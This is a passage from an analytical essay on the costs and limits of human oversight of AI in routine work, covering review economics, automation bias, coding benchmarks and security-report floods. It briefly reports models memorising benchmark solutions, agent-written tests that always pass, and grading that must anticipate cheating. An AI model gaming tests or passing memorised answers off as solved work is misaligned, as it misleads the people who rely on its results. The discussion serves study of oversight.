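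A firm that limits what the system can do doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence in the most dangerous cases. Customers can also start a handover by asking for a person.

For everything else, the firm can check the model's confidence against the firm's own records by grouping past requests by how confident the model was and counting the exceptions in each group. To be 95% sure that exceptions make up less than 1% of a group, the support desk would have to examine about 300 requests from it and find no exceptions. At $5 each, that costs $1,500, which is less than the first detector saves in a week. But 0.45% of the requests that the first detector keeps are exceptions, so a sample of 300 will usually contain at least one, and the desk will then have to examine more. It will also have to repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the thieves change their methods.

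## What oversight costs and when it is worth having

Premise 5 is that the system's failures cost enough that people must oversee the stream. The support desk example seems to support this, since leaving every request to the AI system costs $10,200 a week, while having people handle them all costs $5,000. But reviewers also cost money, and they miss some mistakes.

### The price of a check

Suppose the desk hires reviewers to read every answer before the system acts on it. A review takes nine minutes, compared with 15 minutes to handle a request from scratch, so at $20 an hour it costs $3. When reviewers find an exception, they pass it to the staff, who handle it for $5. If they find all 20, the weekly cost is

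$200 + 1,000 × $3 + 20 × $5 = $3,300

If they find only 14, the other six cost $500 each:

$200 + 1,000 × $3 + 14 × $5 + 6 × $500 = $6,270

The firm would then do better without AI. Reviewers must catch at least 17 of the 20 exceptions for this arrangement to cost less than people alone. Even perfect review costs more than using a mediocre detector to select requests for staff, because reviewers spend nearly all their time on ordinary requests.

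The loss per exception matters as much as the reviewers' skill.

| Loss per exception | AI alone | Reviewers catch 14 | Reviewers catch all 20 | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,200 | $3,870 | $3,300 | $5,000 |
| $250 | $5,200 | $4,770 | $3,300 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $10,200 | $6,270 | $3,300 | $5,000 |

If the loss is $100, AI alone costs less than even perfect review, so paying for the mistakes is cheaper than preventing them. That loss is well below $240, the point at which AI alone and people alone cost the same. Reviewers who catch 14 exceptions are the cheapest option only if the loss is between about $219 and $288. Below that range, AI alone is cheapest, and above it, having people do the work is.

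Adding a check to an automated stream pays only if

v < q × d × (L − h)

where v is the cost of checking one item, q is the share of items that are exceptions, d is the share of exceptions that reviewers catch, L is the loss from a missed exception, and h is the cost of having staff handle one. If L is $100 and reviewers catch everything, the right-hand side is 0.02 × $95, or $1.90, which buys less than six minutes of a reviewer's time. If L is $10, it buys 18 seconds.

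A reviewer takes about as long to understand a low-stakes request as a high-stakes one. Low-value work is therefore often not worth enough to cover the cost of checking it. Low stakes favour automating the work fully and accepting the errors. The firm still needs a reasonable estimate of its average loss from those errors, which is hard to get if the worst cases are very rare.

### Choosing what to ignore

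People also have limited attention, so they may leave some decisions to a machine even when checking them costs no extra money. In their 2018 paper on prediction and judgment, Agrawal and colleagues consider a person who has the final say over many kinds of decision. A machine makes a prediction for each one, and the person may notice something the machine cannot, such as a hidden cost that makes a promising action a bad one. These hidden factors matter more in some kinds of decision than in others. The more kinds the person monitors, the worse they become at spotting hidden costs in any of them.

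The person's best policy is to monitor every kind of decision above a cut-off, Δ*, and leave the rest to the machine. Their input would still improve decisions just below the cut-off, but monitoring one more kind would make the person less alert to the problems that matter more.

Suppose a system's mistakes cost $1,000 a week on refunds and $100 a week on changes of address (the numbers are made up). If a supervisor watches only refunds, they catch 90% of the mistakes there and save $900. If they watch both, they catch 70% of each and save $770. They should ignore changes of address, even though monitoring them would prevent $70 in losses. Agrawal and colleagues also show that the cut-off rises when important decisions become more common, so people leave even more of the minor ones to the machine.

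Complex work often deserves the most attention from reviewers. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) quotes Anthropic economist Peter McCrory as saying that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks. Claude also saves the most time on those tasks. A firm with a few good reviewers would make better use of them there than on password resets.

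The model assumes that people know which kinds of decision matter most. This is a weaker assumption than that they know how much is at stake in each item, which premise 1 rules out. For example, a supervisor may know that refunds matter more than address changes but be unable to tell which address change is part of a fraud.

### Producing an answer and verifying it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build the cost of checking into a general theory of automation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They rank tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and give each one two costs:

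Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the system. The checker's wage is w, their experience is S, and t is the time before anyone learns how the work turned out. A firm finds a task worth automating if the cost of automating it is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task if the cost of verifying it is below a budget B, the most it would pay to be sure of the result. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

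| | Cheap to automate | Expensive to automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Affordable to verify** | Safe industrial zone | Human artisan zone |
| **Too expensive to verify** | Runaway risk zone | Pure tacit zone |

The delay t can matter more than the minutes a reviewer spends checking. A programmer learns within milliseconds that a program won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Whoever approved the investment remains responsible for it until then, and the model includes this in the cost of verifying. Some low-value work also has a long delay. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that the system reset a password, but the firm may not find out for months that a thief requested the reset.

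In this theory, a firm can safely automate a task that nobody could specify completely if someone can afford to verify the result. For example, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the machine found it. Catalini and colleagues reach a version of the critics' conclusion without relying on premise 2, because they see the cost of checking whether the work is right as the obstacle to automation.

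They expect this obstacle to grow. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but people gain experience slowly, and gain less of it once machines do the routine work. Hiring better reviewers may not help, because an expert who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check. However, the paper is theoretical, and its cost curves are assumptions, not estimates.

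For low-value work, the runaway risk zone can be less dangerous than its name suggests. If a mishandled exception costs the support desk $100, a review costs $3 but is worth at most $1.90, so the stream falls in that zone. The firm still saves $2,800 a week by replacing its staff and checking nothing. In the model, the damage depends on both how much work goes unchecked and how far that work departs from what people want. A system that handles 98% of requests correctly and makes small, known losses on the rest does limited damage.

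The warning matters more if somebody else bears the loss. Suppose each exception costs $500, of which the firm pays $100 and the customer $400. The firm still saves $2,800 a week by leaving the system unchecked, while its customers lose $8,000. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition encourages firms to deploy unverified AI in this way, and that strict liability or compulsory insurance would make them spend more on checking. If the desk had to repay the full $500, it would hire good reviewers, install a detector or keep its staff instead of leaving the system unchecked.

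### One check for several steps

A firm can reduce the cost of oversight by checking only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, AI can do it and a person can check the result, or AI can do it and pass the result straight to another AI step. In their model, a chain is a run of AI steps with a single check at the end.

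Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps, and the data scientist would check only the report. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking, but it makes the chain more likely to fail.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes, each AI step succeeds 90% of the time, and the data scientist reruns and rechecks anything that fails. Checking the three steps separately takes an average of 3 × 10 / 0.9, or 33 minutes. Running them as a chain and checking only the final result takes an average of 10 / 0.9³, or 14 minutes. Now suppose the data scientist could do the middle step by hand in five minutes, which is quicker than checking AI's version. The steps before and after it would then need separate checks, bringing the average total to 27 minutes. It is therefore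 better to leave the middle step to AI, even though the person has an advantage at that step.

The advantage of chaining disappears if AI is unreliable. With a 50% success rate at each step, checking the chain takes 80 minutes, while checking the steps separately takes 60. A modest improvement in AI can therefore lead a firm to drop the checks on several steps at the same time.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with people's ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and Anthropic's data on what people used Claude for. They used GPT to put the steps of each occupation in order. As predicted, the steps that AI performed came in consecutive runs. Among occupations with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those whose suitable steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to perform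 them where it also performed the neighbouring steps. These results fit the model, but GPT may have put the steps in the wrong order, and the usage data don't record how carefully people checked the output.

Chaining helps the support desk less than the data scientist. The system can read a message, look up the account and draft a reply in one chain, but 1,000 requests still produce 1,000 answers to check. Chaining removes more oversight from low-value steps inside a larger piece of work, such as fetching the data for a report. Nobody inspects those steps, so the firm relies on the report's reader to notice earlier errors. That reader could easily miss an error such as the use of last year's figures, because the report would look normal.

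### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why people are badly suited to supervising machines. Designers of industrial plants, she wrote, often automated a process because they considered its operators unreliable. The designers then left the tasks they did not know how to automate to those same operators, and asked them to watch for failures and take over when one occurred.

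Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, so when the machine fails, someone out of practice has to deal with an unusually difficult situation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might require the greatest investment in training.

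A reviewer on the support desk would have much the same job. At nine minutes a request, with one exception in 50, they would come across a mistake about once every seven and a half hours.

Reviewers can also defer to the machine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Even these experts accepted many errors they would probably have avoided on their own.

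*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic acceptance of the AI's answer as the main way human-AI teams fail. It discusses a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that such teams performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was the stronger partner. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. But it undermines the assumption that adding a person can only improve results.

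The evidence that reviewers lose their skills is less clear. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopies in which experienced doctors began to use AI routinely. When these doctors then worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. But the study followed only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. Two related measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

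A firm can measure its reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. The support desk could add 20 invented exceptions to the queue each week for $60 in review time. If reviewers caught only 14, the firm would learn, before it had lost much money, that review was costing more than it was worth.

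### Attention at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own staff, published in October 2026, shows how scarce human attention can become when agents do a large share of the work. Wilmers and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck for the agents' output. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that this figure covers interactive sessions, which employees run themselves.

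The half-week of reading for non-technical staff is an overall figure, and departments differ greatly. Hochstein estimates that reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week. These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checking a calculation or a program takes longer than reading it.

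The employees spent some of the time they saved on supervising agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some employees set up agents to review other agents' work or sort their requests for attention. They needed the sorting because the agents were bad at signalling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as a bleeding child would. Handovers like these take up people's attention with trivial questions.

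These figures do not show that all the output needed checking. An agent that waits overnight costs very little, and Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Engineers cannot have been reading everything, yet *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the company deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than human code. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but not about faults nobody has found.

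Outside researchers have also questioned the framing of the study and the motives behind it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) repeats their criticism from the Guardian, which noted that Anthropic might soon list on the stock market. The company sells these agents and benefits if people believe that the agents work faster than anyone can supervise them. The study is good evidence that full review becomes impractical as output grows, but Anthropic's staff do mostly complex and expensive work, so the study doesn't show how much review low-value work needs.

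### AI reviewers and samples

If people are too slow to check everything, a second AI system could check the first. Suppose an AI reviewer costs the support desk $200 a week, catches 14 of the 20 exceptions and wrongly flags 50 ordinary requests. Staff handle all 64. At $500 per missed exception, the weekly cost is

$200 + $200 + 64 × $5 + 6 × $500 = $3,720

Human reviewers who caught the same 14 exceptions would cost $6,270. The firm could also add more AI reviewers. If each one catches 70% of exceptions and their mistakes are independent, two will miss 9% between them and three will miss 2.7%.

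AI reviewers are likely to share some mistakes because they learn from similar data. If four thieves a week copy the wording of honest customers exactly, as in the earlier example, every reviewer that reads only the messages will pass them, and the desk will lose $2,000 a week however many reviewers it adds. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because more work appears to have passed a check while the shared errors remain.

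As with handover, new evidence helps more than another reading of the same message. An AI reviewer could check the login's location or a list of recent thefts, and send a code to the customer's phone if a request seemed suspicious. If that worked well enough, no person would need to handle or check individual requests, and the desk would have full replacement while keeping oversight in the ordinary sense.

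Another way to economise is to check only a sample, which Catalini and colleagues consider inevitable as AI output outgrows the supply of reviewers. Reading 50 of the desk's requests each week takes seven and a half hours and costs $150. The sample will contain about one exception, so checking it prevents few losses directly. Its main purpose is to show whether the system or the requests have changed.

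A small sample is slow to reveal a rise in exceptions. Suppose their share doubles from 2% to 4%. Over four weeks the reviewer will read 200 requests and should expect to find eight exceptions instead of four, but there is nearly a one in five chance of finding five or fewer, which would look normal. If each exception costs $100, the increase will have cost the firm $8,000 by then. The reviewer will also miss mistakes that don't show in the text, and the firm will learn of those only when customers complain.

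Even so, many firms would pay $150 a week to avoid being surprised by a much larger problem. AI would then not fully replace human work in the stream, but it would reduce it from 250 hours a week to seven and a half.

### Oversight for legal reasons and accountability

A check may be compulsory even if it costs more than the losses it prevents, like the human sign-off on X-ray reports in British hospitals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing somebody a loan may be covered, but resetting a password normally would not be.

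Laws that require human oversight do not guarantee accuracy. Ben Green, who studies the regulation of algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued in 2022 that the policies relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggested that people could not do this reliably. In his view, the policies gave the public a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to the employee who approved the decision.

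If the law required human approval for every support desk request, an employee might click "approve" after 30 seconds. That would cost $167 a week, compared with $3,000 for a careful nine-minute review of each request, but it might prevent no losses. A law that requires approval without setting a standard for it gives the firm a reason to choose the 30-second approval.

Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. This moves much of the oversight from individual decisions to the system as a whole. A firm could adopt a similar rule for its support desk by testing reviewers with planted exceptions before relying on their reviews.

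Accountability means that somebody has to explain a decision, correct it if it was wrong and bear the consequences. Firms can lose this when they automate. In a Fortune article (2026) about a Boston Consulting Group study of companies that treat AI systems as employees, a consultant named Kropp describes people "passing the buck", which creates more work for their colleagues. A firm can avoid some of this by making a named manager responsible for the stream and letting customers appeal to a person. If ten customers a week appealed, handling their requests would cost $50. People would still handle individual items, but only when a customer asked.

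Insurance can compensate for failures without anyone having to inspect each item. Catalini and colleagues expect AI suppliers to compete by guaranteeing results and paying for failures. If exceptions on the support desk cost $500 each, a supplier would have to charge more than $10,200 a week to cover them, unless it could prevent some of them. If they cost $100 each, it could charge $2,500 a week and make $300. The firm would then pay half what its staff had cost, and customers who lost money could claim it from the supplier.

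## Evidence from software work

Of all office work, software is where the critics' argument should be weakest. Engineers can run a program to see whether it works, which they can't do with a legal opinion or a marketing plan. They also write automated tests, small programs that check how the main one behaves, and these serve as a partial specification. Teams can usually undo a bad change in minutes. AI companies can also train models on a vast number of coding problems and score the answers automatically. If people still have to check minor software work, they will probably have to check minor work elsewhere too, and they may have to do so even if software no longer needs them, because other office work lacks these advantages.

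Much of the evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, reads each request and decides whether to merge it into the official version.

### Four kinds of minor work

Developers tend to put four kinds of work in the low-value category: updating dependencies, making small fixes, writing tests and sorting bug reports.

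Automation has come closest to fully replacing human work in updating dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on, and language models had little to do with it. Tools such as Dependabot and Renovate detect new package versions and open pull requests to update them. If the team allows it, they can also merge the updates as soon as the tests pass, without human review.

The dangerous exception is an update that passes the tests but does harm. In September 2025 attackers tricked a developer into giving up his password and released malicious versions of 18 JavaScript packages, disguised as routine updates. Together the packages had more than two billion downloads a week. Other developers noticed within hours, so a team that waited a few days before merging any new version would have been safe. Renovate has a setting for such a delay, which protects the team without anyone on it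 having to recognise the bad update. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the team exempts them.

Larger upgrades still involve people. Developers and AI agents at Google worked together on one complex code migration and finished it six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Small fixes are the best measured of the four. An agent can read a bug report, change the code and run the tests by itself, but a person often still decides whether to merge the result. At Google, for example, developers review AI-generated code.

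Test writing is easy to automate badly, because a test that always passes looks like useful work but catches no bugs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic remedy that runs the agent's new test on the old, broken code. If the test passes there, it doesn't detect the bug, so the software can reject it without a person reading it. This works only where a broken version exists, and it can't show that the test checks for the right behaviour.

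A model can suggest labels for ordinary bug reports, look for duplicates and ask senders for missing details. A wrong label on a minor bug does little harm, but the same queue may contain a report of a security flaw, where a wrong label could do more.

### What passing the tests proves

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became the standard measure of how well AI fixes bugs. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI described them as mostly simple bugs in well-known code, so they resemble the small fixes that firms call low-value. The model receives a bug report and the code from before a developer fixed the bug. Its change has to pass two sets of tests that it doesn't see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes before and after the developer's fix, and checks whether the model's change has broken anything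 else.

To make the tests fair, OpenAI had asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. It nevertheless gave up the benchmark in February 2026, for reasons it set out in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

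In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that were irrelevant to whether the bug was fixed. One problem, from a tool called Pylint, was to make diagrams take account of Python's type hints. The tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct solution failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the bug report. For example, a report about the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but the developer's original change fixed three, and the tests covered them all.

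These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for many of the remaining apparent failures.

Some successes were misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions word for word, evidently because the material was in their training data.

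OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public problems. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of those problems were also broken. Some had the opposite fault from the Pylint problem, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

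The second audit also shows how far AI can sort defective items. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect problems. Agents did most of the tedious work, running the tests and reading the code for each problem, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 problems as broken, which was more lenient than the engineers who reviewed the same suspects and marked 249. The largest difference was in tests that checked too little. The engineers marked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

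This evidence supports Premise 2. Most of these bugs were simple, and several experts looked at every problem, but they failed to produce a complete and fair statement of what a correct fix would do. However, the original developers had written the tests to check their own change, not to define every acceptable solution. The audits also support the defenders' case, since many of the rejected fixes were right. The model had interpreted the bug report well enough, but a gap in the specification led the grader to reject its fixes.

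### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A code change can pass every test and still be one that no maintainer wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The bugs were small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

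The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

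The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human repairs, which matters as much as the gap. They had no complete specification of a good change either, or at least none that different maintainers would apply the same way.

METR notes that the agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. The maintainers could not use their projects' usual automatic checks, which made the review less realistic, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better instructions would probably have removed many of the objections.

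Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark to grade directly whether a code change is good enough to merge. Maintainers write the criteria for tasks from their own projects and separate blockers, which would stop a merge, from less important points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the criteria it meets, weighted by importance. Software does the grading, using a language model to judge qualities such as readability.

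Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the easier version. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Fable's average score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of its changes cleared every blocker, because a change that fails a blocker scores zero and no change can score more than 100%. If the changes that cleared every blocker scored 80% on average, then 61% of all changes cleared them (0.491 ÷ 0.8). The average therefore does not mean that a maintainer would refuse 51% of Fable's changes.

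FrontierCode is also a harsh test for automating low-value work. It uses deliberately difficult tasks, many of which involve changes across several files, while a firm's minor fixes look more like those in METR's study. A model that fails half of FrontierCode's tasks may do much better on minor fixes. Cognition also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools for the work its benchmark measures.

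### What reviewers object to

The maintainers in METR's study gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: poor code quality, which included ignoring the project's conventions; breaking another part of the program; and failing to fix the bug. The Decoder notes that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors rather than style.

Lu and colleagues describe a subtler objection. The task was to write one function for printing warnings in a C++ program and to use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning would be saved. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker.

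One more sentence in the instructions would have prevented it. Other conventions are just as easy to write down, and a project needs to do so only once because they apply to every later change. Models follow long specifications well. Cognition cites a task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions even specify that the number 1 and the value "True" must count as equal. A firm with many similar fixes to make can therefore remove many of the objections about quality by improving its written guidelines.

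Guidelines help less with what Cognition calls thoroughness. Suppose a bug report describes a fault in one part of a program, and a similar part that the report doesn't mention has the same fault. A good developer fixes both. The person who wrote the report could have asked for both repairs only after finding the second fault, which is much of the work. A general instruction to look for similar bugs would help, but the agent would still have to find them. More training would probably help more than a longer specification.

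A specification does even less for a change that fails to repair the bug. The instruction to repair it was already there.

FrontierCode also gives an idea of how much work a nearly complete specification takes. More than 20 experienced developers each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote, so the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours. Grading criteria need more care than instructions to a colleague because they have to cover every solution a model might try, including attempts to cheat. Still, a firm would be unlikely to spend a working week specifying a 17-line fix.

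Human developers leave gaps too. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and checks of the merged code often found cases its developers had missed. In one project, an agent found a security flaw that the maintainers had overlooked. Some changes that people approve would therefore also fail the standard that the models are failing.

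### Practice inside the laboratories

AI companies have the best models and the most experience with them, so their own practices are a useful guide to which work runs without people. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later, and then 75%. At Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, AI made 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026).

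Yet only 11.9% of the laboratory's merge requests were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote parts of the code themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that "humans remain involved" even though some parts of AI research are becoming automated.

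The 88% figure shows that most software work at a leading laboratory still involves people, but not whether the lowest-value work does. It covers everything the laboratory does, including difficult research. If minor fixes made up a tenth of all changes, AI could handle every one of them alone and the overall figure would hardly look different. The share of changes that meet the definition of full replacement may also be lower than 11.9%, because even a "fully autonomous" change could involve two rounds of instructions, and a person may have read it before the merge.

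*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed only a light check.

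The engineers gave Claude work that was easy to verify, dull, or unimportant, such as code they would soon throw away. This fits the business plan quite closely, since they handed over low-stakes work first. But they often kept very small tasks for themselves. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes, and another found that explaining the background took longer than doing the job.

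Claude also did minor work that nobody had been doing. The employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with it would not have happened otherwise. In Claude Code, the company's coding tool, 8.6% of tasks were small repairs that people would normally put off. Automating such work doesn't take it away from anyone, because no one had time for it before.

These findings are dated. The best models the staff had then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input. Employees must have been delegating far more by August 2026, when agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees did. But that ratio is not a share of employees' work, so it can't replace the earlier figure of 0% to 20%.

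Faster coding has had less effect on finished software than these numbers might suggest, partly because, as Boonstra (2026) of Google Cloud writes, the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a moderate increase in new apps across four large marketplaces and no increase in total use. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for such a relationship, with equal weights for simplicity, output is

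Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. If both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26%. People hold back the rest because somebody has to decide what to build, test it with customers and release it. The estimate is an average for the whole process, however. A stream of dependency updates needs few such decisions, so AI can replace people more easily there.

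### Security reports

Security reports are a clear example in software of work whose value becomes known late. Suppose somebody tells a project that an unusual input crashes its program. The crash may be a nuisance that only one user will ever encounter, or it may let an attacker take over every computer that runs the program. Reports of the two kinds of crash carry the same label, and their first lines may be nearly identical.

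Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software flaws entered the public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or about 1,400 in 100,000, and that this share has barely changed. The number of exploited flaws must therefore have roughly doubled too, so the additional reports can't all be trivial.

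Suppose software sorts the 100,000 flaws and flags 90% of the 1,400 that attackers exploit, along with 10% of the rest. About one in nine of the 11,120 flaws it flags is exploited. It also misses 140 exploited flaws, which nobody then reviews, and an attack using one of them may cost more than the sorting saved.

To sort a report properly, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by triggering it on purpose, and check that it isn't already known. They then have to find out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, since a program may contain a defective function that it never uses. Finally, they have to work out what an attacker would gain and how likely an attack is.

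A rating made without these steps can be badly wrong. In 2023 a US government database listed a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw made curl retry a download too soon if a user had set it to wait an absurdly long time, and the developers had fixed it years before as an ordinary bug. The database later lowered the rating to 3.3.

AI is good at the steps that a computer can check. An agent can write an input meant to trigger a suspected flaw, run the program and see whether it crashes. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the finalists' automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43. Models have improved a lot since then. Agents can also trace whether a program ever calls a faulty function, and statistical tools estimate the chance that attackers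 will exploit a known flaw within 30 days.

The remaining steps depend on facts outside the code. A flaw in a program for opening files matters much more on a computer that opens files from strangers than on one that holds only test data, and the firm's records may not show which computer is which. Some reports describe behaviour that the developers intended, and only the project's maintainers can decide whether to keep it. The likelihood of an attack also depends on the attackers, who may exploit a flaw because a report has just drawn attention to it.

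Firms could avoid much of this sorting if repairs took so little work that they could fix every flaw, just as Bing could test more ideas without ranking them first. AI is reducing that work. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google gave the model to trusted security teams before its general release. A company that only uses the software may then do better to install every update automatically than to judge each flaw.

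The maintainers who have to produce those updates can't avoid the problem so easily. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found, and Infosecurity Magazine describes VulnCheck's critical review of it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and a project can repair a flaw before anybody updates the ledger. Even so, finding flaws has become much faster than dealing with them. AI-written patches don't close that gap by themselves, because a maintainer still has to decide whether to merge each one, and a hasty security patch can break the program for everyone who uses it.

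### Floods of reports

The curl project used to pay people who reported real security flaws, and language models made it easy to send in convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI text. About 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a genuine flaw. Three or four people worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours each. If three people spend an hour each on a report and one report in 20 is genuine, the project spends 60 hours reviewing reports for every real flaw it finds.

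The senders had put almost no effort into their reports and could leave the checking to the maintainers, who could not safely ignore a report just because most of the others were nonsense. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports to give people less reason to send bad ones. This changed the work around the stream of reports, as the telephone company did when it made callers dial, and it did not require anyone to get better at recognising bad reports.

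By the spring of 2026 Stenberg was receiving much less nonsense, but so many good reports that he spent hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, described the same change on the kernel's security mailing list, which had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most of them were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

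## Evidence from other knowledge work

Most office work has no equivalent of the automated tests that show whether a bug fix works. A floor plan or a sales quote has to satisfy the person who asked for it. Researchers have therefore given AI agents work that professionals had already done, and in most cases had experts compare the results.

### Freelance projects

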